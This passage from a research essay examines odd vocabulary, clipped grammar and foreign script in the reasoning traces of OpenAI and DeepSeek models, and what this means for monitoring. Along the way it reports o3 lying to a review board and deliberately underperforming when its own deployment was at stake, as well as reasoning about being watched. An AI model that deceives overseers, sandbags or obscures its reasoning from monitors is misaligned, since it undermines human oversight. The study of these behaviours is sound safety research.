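The timing is much better established than the cause. Comparing copies from before and after safety training can't isolate the effect of one step, and Schoen accepted that the finding doesn't show that supervised fine-tuning must damage legibility. In the 2025 study, OpenAI and Apollo gave o3 a further, experimental round of deliberative alignment with rules against deception. A member of the team explains in the talk *Can you just train models not to scheme?* that the supervised stage of this round put some pressure on the reasoning, while the reinforcement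 learning rewarded only outcomes. Hobbhahn told Wiblin that the extra round had almost no effect on how often the odd words appeared, which is some evidence against fine-tuning as the cause. But the damage may already have been done, or something particular to the first round may have caused it. Testing a copy of o3 trained without the fine-tuning step would help to identify the cause.

Safety training also changed how often the traces contained metagaming, but the effect differed between tests. Between the late checkpoint and the released o3, the share of traces with metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% in Log Falsification and only from 62.1% to 58.3% in the Impossible Coding Task. In the sandbagging test, it rose from 23.5% to 54.5%. Counts of "watchers" in the released model would probably vary with these figures even if the word's meaning had stopped changing. Schoen and Nitishinskaya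 could not yet tell whether the fall in Log Falsification meant that o3 had stopped reasoning about oversight or had only stopped writing that reasoning down.

o3's worst loops appeared after OpenAI had fine-tuned the model on example traces, so garbled text doesn't prove that a model's reasoning was never trained. This complicates Schoen's argument that messy traces are less worrying than clean ones. Schoen reasons that a model that writes in smooth, polite English may have learned to make its reasoning look acceptable, while garbled reasoning probably developed without that pressure. Schoen does call the correlation imperfect, and o3 is a good example of why.

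### Whether the words do any work

Schoen informally estimates that the odd terms make a lot of sense about a third of the time and little sense otherwise. The estimate comes from extensive reading, not a scored sample. It reflects how often a person can understand the terms, which may differ from how often the terms help the model reach an answer.

Schoen thinks the words are much closer to pure noise than to steganography, in which a model hides information in innocent-looking text, but that they carry some signal the model can use. The proposed history is that the model repeated certain words for no particular reason and then sometimes found a use for them. This fits the observation that some uses make sense and others don't. It fits less well with the finding that the long loops appeared only after safety training, unless a milder kind of repetition was already happening before then.

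Saving tokens is a poor explanation for these words. Labenz had suspected a length penalty, but noticed that the traces also copy out the prompt and the survey questions word for word, which such a penalty would discourage. Schoen agreed that o3 seemed to have tokens to spare, and thought that its terminology drifted because nothing pushed it back towards standard English. Schoen also compared the traces to shorthand notes on a phone, which partly make sense when you reread them. That is closer to the idea that models imitate human note-taking, although people don't usually write a word like "overshadow" three times in a row in their notes.

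The repetition might help the model even if the words have no meaning, because every extra token gives it more computation. Schoen pointed to work by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, and to later experiments on open models, which found that models can get some benefit from long runs of filler such as dots. A variant of 1a3orn's deletion test could check this for o3 by replacing every "overshadow" with a dot. If o3's loops work like filler, the replacement should do little harm.

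Outsiders can't run that experiment on o3 because OpenAI has not released its parameters. Schoen had hoped to study the wording in GPT-OSS-120b, one of OpenAI's open-weight models, but was disappointed to find that its traces don't have the same degraded language. Apollo also had not published any results on o3's internal activity while it writes these words.

The closest thing to a direct test involved plainer language. In the 2025 study, OpenAI and Apollo edited the model's traces. The model took more covert actions when they removed passages in which it reasoned that it was being evaluated, and fewer when they inserted such passages. So the content of a trace can influence what the model does next. If "watchers" expresses the same idea as "someone is evaluating this", removing the sentences that contain it should have a similar effect. We can't conclude anything about "illusions" from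 these edits.

Over capabilities training, o3 mentioned reward more often and also searched its surroundings for a grader more often. In the survey test, it looked through the files for code that defined one. "Grader" is an ordinary English word, but these searches make it more plausible that "scoreboard" and "aggregator" refer to something the model takes into account when it acts.

Odd vocabulary is only part of what makes these traces hard to interpret. In the survey test, the model writes in nearly plain English that the request is obviously a disguised test of deception, reasons for pages more, and then lies to the review board anyway. In a forum introduction to *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, one of its authors wrote that the reasoning is so long, non-linear and dependent on the model's own vocabulary that it fits many mutually exclusive explanations of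 why the model acted as it did. The team published whole transcripts for that reason.

Schoen told The Cognitive Revolution that ruling out innocent readings of the traces was probably the most time-consuming step of the 2025 study. In perhaps 50% or 60% of the sandbagging cases, the trace included five or more reasons for getting questions wrong, such as confusion about the instructions or a belief that the user wanted wrong answers. The researchers changed the consequences of a high score one at a time and found that the model underperformed only when its own deployment or capabilities were at stake.

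## GPT-5 and its successors: inherited words, foreign script and shorter sentences

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, four months after o3, and its traces contained some of the same odd words. METR read a number of these traces for its evaluation of the model and saw "marinade" many times, but could not work out for certain what it meant. In one excerpt, GPT-5 is writing a program that gets a weaker model to solve coding problems. The text is clipped but easy to follow until GPT-5 writes "Now we also must ensure marinade", followed by a note about calling the weaker model.

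A second excerpt from the same evaluation is far less coherent. Lines such as "Ear illusions", "Now overshadow" and "Now sedation" appear between ordinary remarks about saving a trained model, and several lines have stray quotation marks where a word should be. One reader noted that o3 had not done this. Another called the excerpt cherry-picked and chose a more typical one, in which GPT-5 reasons its way to refusing a hacking request. It has some clipped sentences, like "But the scoring might penalize", but no strange vocabulary.

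### Asking the model what "marinade" means

One user told GPT-5 that it often used "marinade" in its reasoning and asked what the word meant in METR's excerpt. GPT-5 answered that the word was shorthand for a hard requirement, something that must be "baked into" the solution. This fits the excerpt, where the program seems to need the weaker model. But another user asked a similar question several times, got unrelated answers, including "let this soak in", and concluded that the model was guessing.

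That is the most likely explanation. The trace came from someone else's conversation, so GPT-5 had no memory of it and could only infer a meaning from the surrounding words in the excerpt. The question also described the word as GPT-5's own habit, which invites an answer about private shorthand. If training had given "marinade" a settled meaning that GPT-5 could report, its answers should have agreed.

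Inconsistent answers don't prove that the word has no function, though. Most English speakers use "the" correctly but would struggle to state the rule. A test on o3 is hard to interpret for the same reason. A user asked o3 to think about a phrase made from eight of its own odd words until it figured the phrase out. o3 treated the phrase as a puzzle, converting word lengths into letters and trying a shift cipher. Partway through, it began producing the odd words itself, repeated one 14-word string 14 times, added "(lol)" and went back to ciphers. It never connected its own output with the phrase in the question. The user took this as a sign that the words were meaningless even to o3. Another participant replied that a model's failure to explain the words is weak evidence of whether it can use them while reasoning.

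Commenters suggested better tests, such as showing a model the sentence without saying where it came from, or having it continue the text after "ensure marinade, meaning". Another is to look for a consistent pattern in a model's internal activity whenever the word occurs, but only OpenAI could do this for GPT-5.

An even weaker piece of evidence is a user's post of what looked like a GPT-5 trace about Rubik's cubes and group theory, full of "marinade", "illusions" and "parted". The user's prompt contained all three words, so the model may have copied them. Someone else tried the visible part of the prompt twice and got nothing similar.

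### METR's reading of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

METR next published an examination of OpenAI's traces in November 2025, covering 81 transcripts from the coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Thirty came from Agentic Misalignment, a set of stories in which a model has the chance to commit blackmail, leak information or let someone die, with ten runs of each story. Another 20 came from the Subversion Strategy Evals scenarios. The remaining 31 came from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and 11 of those used an early checkpoint.

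METR published two excerpts that are odd in different ways. In the first, the model is deciding whether to reuse stored solutions to programming problems, and writes that some "may be invalid due to banned crates or code illusions". A crate is a package of code in the programming language Rust. "Code illusions" seems to mean code that looks right but isn't. That is close to the ordinary sense of "illusion", as are o3's more intelligible uses of the word.

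The second excerpt comes from the story about letting someone die. Kyle, an executive who is about to delete the model, is trapped, and the model could cancel the emergency services. It writes "if Kyle incapacitated perhaps wipe stops", which in full English would be "if Kyle **is** incapacitated, perhaps **the** wipe stops". Only function words are missing, and the meaning is clear. The model did not cancel the emergency services in any of the ten runs.

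In its main discussion, METR reported limited evidence that the newer model used less of the non-standard language in its traces than GPT-5 did. In the appendix, it wrote that the traces seemed similar in character to GPT-5's overall. Both can be true if the same kinds of odd wording occurred less often, but METR gave no count for either model.

The comparison was also uneven. METR had run GPT-5 on the Agentic Misalignment stories without access to its traces, so it had no GPT-5 reasoning to compare for 30 of the 81 transcripts. METR was also looking mainly for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. Staff read all 30 Agentic Misalignment traces. They screened the other 51 with a GPT-5-based monitor for sandbagging, which would not be expected to flag a stray "illusions", and reviewed the seven transcripts it flagged. All seven were false alarms.

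One participant in an online discussion similarly wrote that GPT-5.1's reasoning was less weird and more human-like than o3's. If the odd words did become rarer, it isn't clear why. OpenAI told METR that it had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning in its traces. METR did not verify this, and even if it is true, OpenAI could still have trained the model on tidier examples.

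### Foreign script in GPT-5.3-Codex

Three months later, a different oddity appeared in another coding model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) includes results from Apollo Research, which tested a near-final version for deception and sabotage. Apollo found that the model often put non-English words in its reasoning, and measured the share of reasoning tokens in non-Latin scripts, such as Chinese characters or Cyrillic:

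| Model | Reasoning tokens in non-Latin script | Roughly one token in |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.016% | 6,250 |
| GPT-5.2 ("Robin Alpha" version) | 0.012% | 8,300 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.55% | 180 |

A 10,000-token trace from GPT-5.3-Codex would contain about 55 such tokens on average, compared with one or two for the earlier models. The rate is about 34 times GPT-5's and 46 times that of the GPT-5.2 version. The measure misses foreign words in the Latin alphabet, such as Spanish ones. It also counts tokens rather than words, and a single foreign word can take several tokens.

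According to Apollo, the foreign words often fit the meaning of the English sentence around them. An invented example is "The test 失败 because the file is missing", where the Chinese word means "fails". A reader who knows the language, or has a translator, can understand the full sentence. Random sampling errors probably don't explain these substitutions, because they would usually produce a word that doesn't fit.

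But Apollo also found that foreign words were more frequent when the reasoning had degraded into repetitive loops. A few long loops could therefore account for most of the 0.55% average, and a typical trace could have very few foreign tokens. Separate rates for looping and normal text would show whether GPT-5.3-Codex mixes languages regularly or mostly in loops.

The cause is just as uncertain. DeepSeek's R1-Zero also mixed languages, so a similar drift could have happened here. Some foreign words may save tokens, but Apollo's published results don't include the comparison that would test this. They also omit a figure for GPT-5.2-Codex, the previous coding model, so the increase may have started before GPT-5.3-Codex.

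### "Caveman" phrasing in GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5

In 2026 users began to report that newer OpenAI models reasoned in very short, ungrammatical sentences. Their evidence is a handful of logs and fragments, and they did not have the access that METR and Apollo had.

The only count comes from Douglas, a developer who runs AI agents on a software product and switched two of them from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to GPT-5.4. Douglas's *GPT 5.4 thinks like a person under pressure* compares the "thoughts" that one agent logged under each model. With GPT-5.4, 64% began with "Need", as in "Need extract error", against 0.4% with Sonnet. GPT-5.4's thoughts were also more often very short or very long than Sonnet's. About 27% had fewer than 50 characters, compared with 7% of Sonnet's, and 12% had more than 800, compared with 3%. The long ones were structured summaries of what the agent had done.

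Douglas also classed 85% of GPT-5.4's thoughts as telegraphic, against 58% of Sonnet's, but the definition is too loose to be very useful. It counts any thought with no article in its first six words, and normal English sentences often have none. "Let me review and approve it", from one of Sonnet's thoughts, is an example. The figure for "Need" is more informative because the gap is large and Sonnet was doing the same job.

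The sample is small, with 67 thoughts from about an hour of GPT-5.4's work, compared with 2,149 from Sonnet. The logged thoughts may also differ from the hidden reasoning trace. An agent can write notes between actions as part of its visible output, and those notes might be more or less clipped than the trace.

The reports about GPT-5.5 rely on text that was probably closer to the trace. AI-Radar's *The Emergence of an Unexpected "Chain of Thought" from GPT 5.5-medium* relays a fragment that a user of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, received when the model should have been giving an answer. The fragment includes "Need know cwd absolute", where "cwd" is short for "current working directory". The nickname "caveman mode" comes from a Reddit post about another alleged leak. Techyon's *GPT 5.5 "secret sauce" is just having the thinking be some stupid* summarises the post and stresses that it concerned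 a single unofficial trace.

Researchers who recovered hidden traces from several companies' models obtained a similar sample. In the part that Willison (2026) reproduces in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, GPT-5.5 plans the code for a website with lines such as "Need create components" and "Need maybe not need". The matching style makes the user reports more credible because the researchers obtained their sample independently.

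All of these fragments drop the "to" after "need", as OpenAI's olympiad model did in July 2025. The omission appears in both mathematics and programming, and in models released many months apart. Either the later models learned it from earlier ones, or OpenAI's training keeps producing it. A length penalty could be the cause, since each dropped "to" saves a token, but the fragments also contain unnecessary words, as in "Need maybe not need", which uses four words to record that the model hasn't decided.

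None of the published GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 fragments contains "marinade" or "overshadow". The fragments show that clipped grammar can occur without the strange vocabulary, but they are too short to establish that the models have stopped using those words.

### What OpenAI has reported about the wording

Around the time of GPT-5.4, OpenAI described its models' reasoning as "generally interpretable and easy to monitor". This is consistent with the reports of caveman wording, because a person or a monitoring model can easily follow ungrammatical text such as "Need know cwd absolute". A monitor's success rate is therefore a poor measure of grammar. The commentary *GPT 5.5 The System Card* reports that monitorability was mostly similar to past models' for GPT-5.5, the model with the most reports of caveman wording.

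OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* also tested whether models can follow prompt instructions about how to write their traces, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain keywords. Across 13 models and more than 13,000 tasks, frontier models complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. Models often wrote in their traces that they were breaking the rule, then kept breaking it.

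The result suggests that the style of a trace is mostly fixed and that the model can't easily change it on request. OpenAI also tracked an open-weight model, OLMo, through reinforcement learning, and its ability to follow such instructions fell more than tenfold. A user who asked GPT-5.5 to reason in full sentences, or to stop writing "marinade", would probably see little change. This is an extrapolation, because OpenAI doesn't list either instruction among its examples.

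### Astra leaves out steps as well as words

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, seems to shorten its reasoning in another way. In *Capable yet Parsimonious*, Luo, Ren and colleagues (2026) compared how Astra, its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol and two Claude models reasoned about the same problems. They could not see the hidden traces, so they studied reasoning the models wrote elsewhere.

One problem involves subtracting one equation from another. The result is:

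ab + b² − ac − c² = 3(b − c)

The left side factors into (b − c)(a + b + c). If b and c differ, dividing both sides by b − c leaves a + b + c = 3. Claude Opus 4.8 writes out every step, and Sol writes most of them in brief sentences. Astra writes only "Subtract first two gives (b-c)(a+b+c-3)=0 so sum3."

"So sum3" leaves out "the" and "is", as the olympiad proofs do. But Astra also skips the expansion and the condition that b and c must differ, which Sol and Opus both include. Anyone who knows English can restore a missing "is", but restoring the condition takes algebra, and a reader who doesn't notice that it is missing can't check the argument properly.

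Another example is counting the valence electrons, the outer electrons involved in bonding, in a molecule with 12 carbon, 18 hydrogen and 6 oxygen atoms. Astra directly writes 48 + 18 + 36 = 102, while Opus and Sol first write that each carbon contributes 4, each hydrogen 1 and each oxygen 6.

Luo and colleagues measured the density of the text with zlib, a standard compression program that stores repeated strings only once. Astra's writing was the hardest to compress on all three sets of problems, which covered mathematics, general expert questions and programming. It was also the shortest, and short texts tend to compress poorly whatever their style, so length may explain part of the result. Comparing passages of equal length would separate the effect of density from that of length.

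Another experiment gives a better measure of legibility because researchers gave one model's reasoning to another model to use. Stronger models could use Astra's text with little loss, but weaker ones benefited less and sometimes failed to produce an answer that the text already stated. Developers often use an older or cheaper model to monitor a newer one, so text this dense could hinder monitoring even when an expert human can follow every line.

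It is uncertain how closely these samples match Astra's real traces. Luo and colleagues checked their approach on two open-weight models, whose real traces they could read, and found substantial overlap in vocabulary, but they could not make that check for Astra. They also could not turn off Astra's hidden reasoning completely, so some of the "missing" steps may have been written there. They worded their instructions differently for the two OpenAI models, which might have affected the style.

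OpenAI's own findings are consistent with this, however. Luo and colleagues quote its system card for Astra as describing a reduced "propensity and necessity for verbalizing its reasoning". Reports say Astra does more work before each token, which would reduce its need to write down simple steps. If so, its traces could become shorter without any change in how it uses English.

### Did later models inherit the words?

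The main evidence for inheritance is that "marinade", "illusions" and "overshadow" reappear in GPT-5. Two unrelated models would be unlikely to share such arbitrary words. One reader of traces from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen models found nothing like this wording, so it doesn't seem to be a general result of reinforcement learning.

GPT-5 and o3 could have come to share these words in several ways. OpenAI might have built GPT-5 by continuing to train o3, which already had the habit, or by training a new model on text that o3 produced. Jerry Tworek of OpenAI said in an interview that GPT-5 was in some way like "o3.1", but readers disagreed about whether this meant the same model or just the same methods. Both models might also have started from the same pretrained model, which had a slight tendency to use these words, and reinforcement learning might have amplified that tendency separately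 in each. In that case, GPT-5 would not have learned the words from o3.

Comparing GPT-5 from just before its own reinforcement learning with later versions from that training would help decide between these explanations. If the earlier version already wrote "marinade" often, it probably got the word from o3's parameters or o3's text. If the word was rare at first and became more frequent during training, the third explanation would be more plausible. OpenAI has not published such a comparison.

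OpenAI has, however, documented a similar case in its models' answers. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why ChatGPT began to mention goblins and gremlins so often. Use of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI later found that the word was concentrated in a personality setting called "Nerdy", which accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. By those figures, Nerdy responses averaged about 78 times as many goblin mentions as other responses.

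The creature words came from a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, this reward scored outputs with creature words higher than outputs without them. OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without it. Some of the model's outputs then became examples for supervised fine-tuning. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin", along with unusually many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

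The goblin case shows that text written by earlier models can carry a verbal habit into the training data of a later OpenAI model. It supports the inheritance hypothesis for "marinade" only by analogy, because the goblins appeared in answers, where a reward directly favoured them, whereas no known reward favoured "marinade". But supervised fine-tuning could pass on either word in the same way, whatever first made it common.

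### Why filtering might not remove them

A commenter on *The unintelligibility is ours* asked why developers don't remove traces with odd wording from the next model's training data. Another guessed that they filter lightly and are wary of doing more.

The goblins show that a fix can come too late for a model already in training. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Employees testing it in Codex noticed the goblins at once, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to the model's prompt to suppress them. That fix suits answers, but it would probably work less well on a reasoning trace, because models follow instructions about their reasoning poorly.

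A filter also needs a way to identify odd wording. "Marinade" is easy to find in a trace about code, but a list of banned words would either miss "scoreboard" or delete many sensible uses of it. OpenAI had a milder version of this problem with the creatures, since most mentions of frogs were legitimate. Clipped grammar is even harder to filter because it can affect nearly every sentence. Removing all clipped traces might leave few examples to train on, and rewriting them would mean training the model on reasoning it didn't produce.

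Heavy filtering has a drawback for oversight too. Choosing only clean-looking traces as examples is gentler than the direct pressure on traces that OpenAI says it avoids, but it still teaches the next model what its reasoning should look like. If odd wording is more common in traces from difficult problems, filtering would also remove some of the most useful examples.

Filtering odd words out of the training text may not keep them out of a new model's reasoning. If OpenAI built GPT-5 from o3's parameters, even a perfect filter would not erase what the model had already learned. If filtering only makes a word rare, reinforcement learning can make it common again. OpenAI can avoid the problem, though, since GPT-OSS-120b came out in the same month as GPT-5 and lacks o3's degraded language. OpenAI hasn't explained what it did differently.

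## DeepSeek V3.2's abbreviations and the pressure to save tokens

DeepSeek V3.2, an open-weight model released in December 2025, is a better test of the token-saving explanation than OpenAI's models are, because DeepSeek has stated that its training included a length penalty. The model's reasoning traces contain clipped grammar and invented abbreviations, and readers can check whether these save tokens by counting them with a tokenizer.

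### What DeepSeek has published about the training

In the model's technical report, DeepSeek (2025) lists three reward terms for reasoning tasks: a reward for a correct outcome, a length penalty, and a reward for keeping to one language. It gives no formula for the last two.

DeepSeek wanted shorter traces to make the model cheaper and faster to run. It also trained an experimental variant, V3.2-Speciale, with a reduced length penalty. On the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, V3.2 uses about 16,000 tokens per problem and scores 93.1%, while Speciale uses about 23,000 and scores 96.0%. On GPQA, a graduate-level science test, V3.2 uses 7,000 tokens and scores 82.4%, while Speciale uses 16,000 and scores 85.7%. The extra tokens probably account for some of the improvement, but DeepSeek also trained Speciale only on reasoning tasks and added data and a reward method for mathematical proofs.

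V3.2's style may also have come partly from other models. DeepSeek first used reinforcement learning to train specialist models for mathematics, programming and other fields, then used their outputs as training examples for the final model. If the specialists wrote clipped traces, V3.2 could have learned the style from them before its own length penalty had any effect.

### How a length penalty reinforces a whole trace

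The simplest length penalty deducts a fixed amount for every token:

reward = correct − λ × tokens

"Correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and λ (lambda) is the penalty for each token. V3.2's training then calculates each output's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the output's reward. It does not divide the result by the standard deviation, a step DeepSeek used for R1-Zero.

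Suppose λ is 0.0005 and the model writes four outputs for the same problem. The numbers are invented, and a developer would set λ much lower for traces of 16,000 tokens.

| Output | Answer | Tokens | Reward | Advantage | Advantage without the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | 400 | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 | +0.6 | +0.5 |
| B | right | 800 | 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| C | wrong | 200 | 0 − 0.1 = −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.5 |
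| D | wrong | 1,000 | 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 | −0.7 | −0.5 |

The average reward is 0.2. A and B would get the same advantage without the penalty, but the penalty makes training favour A over B. Every token in A gets the same advantage, +0.6.

Now suppose A is short because the model left out "is" and checked its work once instead of three times. Suppose the model also wrote "Dg" for "dog" 20 times in A, and each "Dg" used one more token than "dog" would have. The abbreviation added 20 tokens, which lowered A's reward by 0.01, but A still has the highest advantage in the group. Training therefore makes "Dg" more likely, along with the habits that did save tokens.

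The penalty pushes only weakly against "Dg". A copy of A with "dog" spelled out would get 0.81 instead of 0.80, and over enough samples that difference should favour the full word. Until then, chance differences in which outputs are right, each worth a full point, can easily hide this 0.01 advantage. In that case, "Dg" would be a spandrel in 1a3orn's sense.

The penalty matters most on easy problems, because if all four outputs are right, only length distinguishes them. According to *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025), a developer can get a comparable effect by adding a length term to the reward instead of subtracting one.

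### Clipped sentences in the ordering puzzles

In 2026, 1a3orn examined V3.2's traces on puzzles that ask for the order of several events, each named after an animal. Anyone can generate endless new puzzles of this kind, so the model has almost certainly not seen a given one before, but the puzzles require only a narrow range of reasoning.

V3.2 began its traces in fairly complete sentences, then increasingly left out verbs and spaces. Using rough counts, 1a3orn found that as a trace went on, forms of "be" made up a smaller share of the words and more punctuation marks had no space after them, as in "1,2,3,4". The decline in forms of "be" appeared at several temperatures. 1a3orn's sample passages come from temperature 0, at which the software always picks the most likely token, so random sampling can't explain the clipped style.

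Short traces can stay close to ordinary prose. When Willison asked V3.2 to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, the trace began with a list of measurements, such as "Wheel radius: 40", and continued in full sentences like "We'll set the origin at the center of the rear wheel."

The wording may become more clipped as a trace goes on because a few clipped sentences make another one more likely. A fixed penalty per token doesn't explain the increase, because the penalty is the same at the start of a trace as at the end. The content probably changes too. A model that restates the clues and then tries out possible orders will use "is" less often in the second part, even if its style stays the same. Comparing the same kind of step early and late in a trace would separate the effect of style from the effect of content.

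V3.2 also sometimes puts a Chinese word in an English sentence, such as 至少 ("at least"). Its language reward may do little to discourage this. If the reward is the share of words in the target language, as it was for R1, one Chinese word in a 2,000-word trace lowers it by only 0.0005. DeepSeek also found that the model's language stayed more consistent when very unlikely tokens were excluded, both when the model wrote its training outputs and when DeepSeek updated it on them. That suggests some language mixing starts when the model happens to sample an unlikely token, which training then reinforces.

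### Abbreviations that cost tokens

In one trace, V3.2 abbreviated each animal's name. 1a3orn checked these in a tokenizer and found that "Dog" and "Fish" are one token each, while "Dg" and "Fs" are two each. "Cat", "Ct", "Bird" and "Bd" are one token each. None of these four abbreviations saves a token, and two of them add one.

The abbreviations might have saved tokens later in the trace, so 1a3orn also checked a longer passage that used them. It was 92 tokens as written and 89 with the words spelled out. The shorthand increased the token count by about 3%, not counting the tokens the model had already used to define the abbreviations.

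1a3orn argued against the idea that length penalties lead models to invent a compressed language. "Dg" doesn't fit that idea, because the abbreviation saves effort only for a person, who writes letter by letter. 1a3orn concluded that the model draws on the style of people working through a problem quickly, which it learned from its pretraining text, and had the same impression after reading hundreds of traces from various open-weight models.

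1a3orn's other evidence is a spelling mistake that another forum user had noticed in a trace. The model wrote 也不知到, which makes no sense, instead of 也不知道 ("also don't know"). The final characters, 到 and 道, are both pronounced *dào*. People often type Chinese by spelling out the sound in Latin letters and choosing a character, so they can easily pick the wrong one. The model presumably learned the mistake from text typed this way.

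The homophone mistake is good evidence that the wording comes from human text, and saving tokens wouldn't explain it. It is weaker evidence that the wording comes from people's working notes, because people can make the same mistake in chat messages and forum posts. 1a3orn had seen such homophones only a few times.

### Dropping words still saves tokens

The comparison of 92 and 89 tokens tests only the effect of spelling, because 1a3orn restored the missing letters but did not add any missing verbs or change anything else in the passage. Leaving out whole words does save tokens, as in the olympiad proofs.

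An invented line in the same style shows the difference. The token counts use 1a3orn's figures for the animal names and one token for each remaining word or punctuation mark.

| Version | Text | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Abbreviated and clipped | So Dg before Ct, Fs not last. | 11 |
| Clipped only | So Dog before Cat, Fish not last. | 9 |
| Full English | So Dog is before Cat, and Fish is not last. | 12 |

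The abbreviations add two tokens and the missing words save three, so the first version is one token shorter than full English. 1a3orn's test is therefore evidence against the idea that abbreviating saves tokens, but it doesn't rule out that leaving out words does.

The missing spaces could help distinguish token saving from imitation of human notes. If DeepSeek's tokenizer treats spaces as OpenAI's published ones do, a model that had learned to save tokens would drop them mainly before digits, while one imitating hasty typing would drop them before words as well. 1a3orn's count combines spaces missing before digits with those missing before words.

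The choice of animals also limits the test. Abbreviating "dog" can't save tokens because the word is already a single token, but replacing a long surname with its initial can. If V3.2 learned to abbreviate on problems with long names, the habit could save tokens on average and still waste them in these puzzles. Puzzles with longer names would show whether the model abbreviates more when doing so saves tokens.

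Prompting experiments on older models also suggest that dropping grammar is a better way to save tokens than abbreviating words. In *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?*, Lee, Che and Peng (2025) gave five models different instructions for shortening their reasoning on three sets of maths problems. On one set, GPT-4o used 585 tokens on average and got 80.8% right when asked to think step by step. It used 275 tokens and got 74.2% right when told to abbreviate words as much as possible, and used 189 tokens and got 78.8% right when told not to use proper grammar. The grammar instruction produced shorter reasoning than the abbreviation instruction in all 15 combinations of model and problem set, and more accurate reasoning in ten of them.

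Missing function words can't account for a fall from 585 tokens to 189, so the instruction must also have led GPT-4o to leave out steps or explanations. In a sample from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the reasoning begins "lemme help u with this", which is how people write text messages, so a model that has to write badly seems to do it the way people do.

The two explanations can both be right. A commenter on 1a3orn's essay suggested that models imitate human shorthand rather than choosing the most efficient wording. A length penalty could favour terse traces, and the model could write them in a style it already knows, including abbreviations that save pen strokes but not tokens. Other commenters replied that language can also drift with no gain in efficiency.

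### Experiments that change the penalty

OpenAI's *monitoring monitorability* lists length penalties as one reason to expect traces to become harder to monitor. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) provide the most direct test of how a penalty affects grammar in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*. They trained a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to turn structured descriptions of events into English sentences. Most descriptions allowed two correct wordings, one a token shorter than the other, such as "knew the answer was wrong" and "knew that the answer was wrong". A program accepted either wording.

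The reward was the formula above plus a format check. Clark and colleagues set λ at 0, 0.01, 0.03 or 0.1 and ran each setting three times, with and without a penalty for straying from the original model. Without the penalty for straying, the model learned to leave out the optional "that" more than 98% of the time in every run with a length penalty. Nobody had told the model to be brief or that shorter wordings existed.

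The runs with neither penalty matter just as much for the drift explanation, because their preference for the shorter wording ended up anywhere from 0% to 100%. Training pushed the grammar to extremes even though neither wording earned more reward, so an unusual habit doesn't prove that training included a length penalty. With the length penalty, all the runs moved in the same direction.

When a penalty for straying is present, the best possible outcome of training follows a simple rule:

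new odds of the shorter wording = old odds × e^(λ × tokens saved ÷ β)

β (beta) is the strength of the penalty for straying, which was 0.04 in these runs. If a model starts with both wordings equally likely and the shorter one saves one token, a λ of 0.01 raises its share from 50% to about 56%, and a λ of 0.1 raises it to about 92%. The smaller β is, the bigger the change. DeepSeek writes that a weak penalty for straying, or none at all, can work best for mathematics, so even a low price per token could in principle change V3.2's grammar a lot.

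By the same rule, a length penalty should make "Dg" less likely than "Dog". V3.2 uses "Dg", which suggests that its training was far from this ideal outcome, at least for single tokens. That is plausible because the length of a 16,000-token trace depends far more on how many times the model rechecks its work than on a single token. Clark and colleagues' outputs had at most 64 tokens, so a single "that" made a visible difference to their length.

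The habit of dropping words spread only a little. The models also left out "that" in related constructions they had not been trained on, such as "was sure the door was locked". Clark and colleagues tested four unrelated ways to save tokens and found that only one became more common, the use of "the old house's roof" for "the roof of the old house", and only without the penalty for straying. The models had learned specific ways to save tokens rather than a general tendency to write briefly. They were also writing single sentences with no reasoning trace, so the experiment shows that a length penalty can make a model drop grammatical words, but not that one had this effect on V3.2.

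On reasoning tasks, models seem to save tokens mostly by doing less. In *side effects of length penalty in rl*, Luc Feron and a co-author describe training Qwen3-4B, another small open-weight model, on maths problems in early 2026. Their penalty applied only to correct answers and depended on how long each was compared with the other correct ones:

reward = correct × (1 − α × relative length)

Relative length runs from 0 to 1, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Training with the penalty cut the model's output to about 15% of its original length, with no degenerate text observed. The model wrote "wait" less often per token, which suggests that it reconsidered its work less. When asked to count the spelling mistakes in a long text, the original model checked each word and was right 94% of the time. After the training, it was right 84% of the time, and in half of its wrong answers it had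 checked whole paragraphs at once. The experiment didn't measure how often the model used articles or forms of "be", so clipped grammar could have increased unnoticed.

Counts of particular words can also mislead, because shorter traces contain fewer of them even if the style stays the same. In *Leash* (2025), which tests a penalty that adjusts its own strength during training, average length fell from 16,900 tokens to 6,200, and planning words such as "First" and "Step" fell from 30.5 to 9.2 per trace. Most of the drop in planning words came from the shorter length, since their rate fell only from about 1.8 to 1.5 per thousand tokens.

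A high penalty per token can also raise a model's reward even when it gets more answers wrong. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) reports a run with the simple formula and a λ of 0.005 on a model with about a billion parameters. On school-level maths problems, average length fell from 78.4 tokens to 29.4 and accuracy fell from 53.9% to 35.6%. By that formula, the average reward still rose from about 0.15 to 0.21, because using fewer tokens added more reward than the lower accuracy took away.

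None of these experiments used V3.2. A closer test would give V3.2 and Speciale the same ordering puzzles and count the forms of "be" at the same points in their traces. If the length penalty causes the clipping, Speciale should keep more forms of "be". If both models clip equally, the cause is more likely something they share, such as their pretraining text.

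## Gibberish from DeepSeek R1 and the part played by the host

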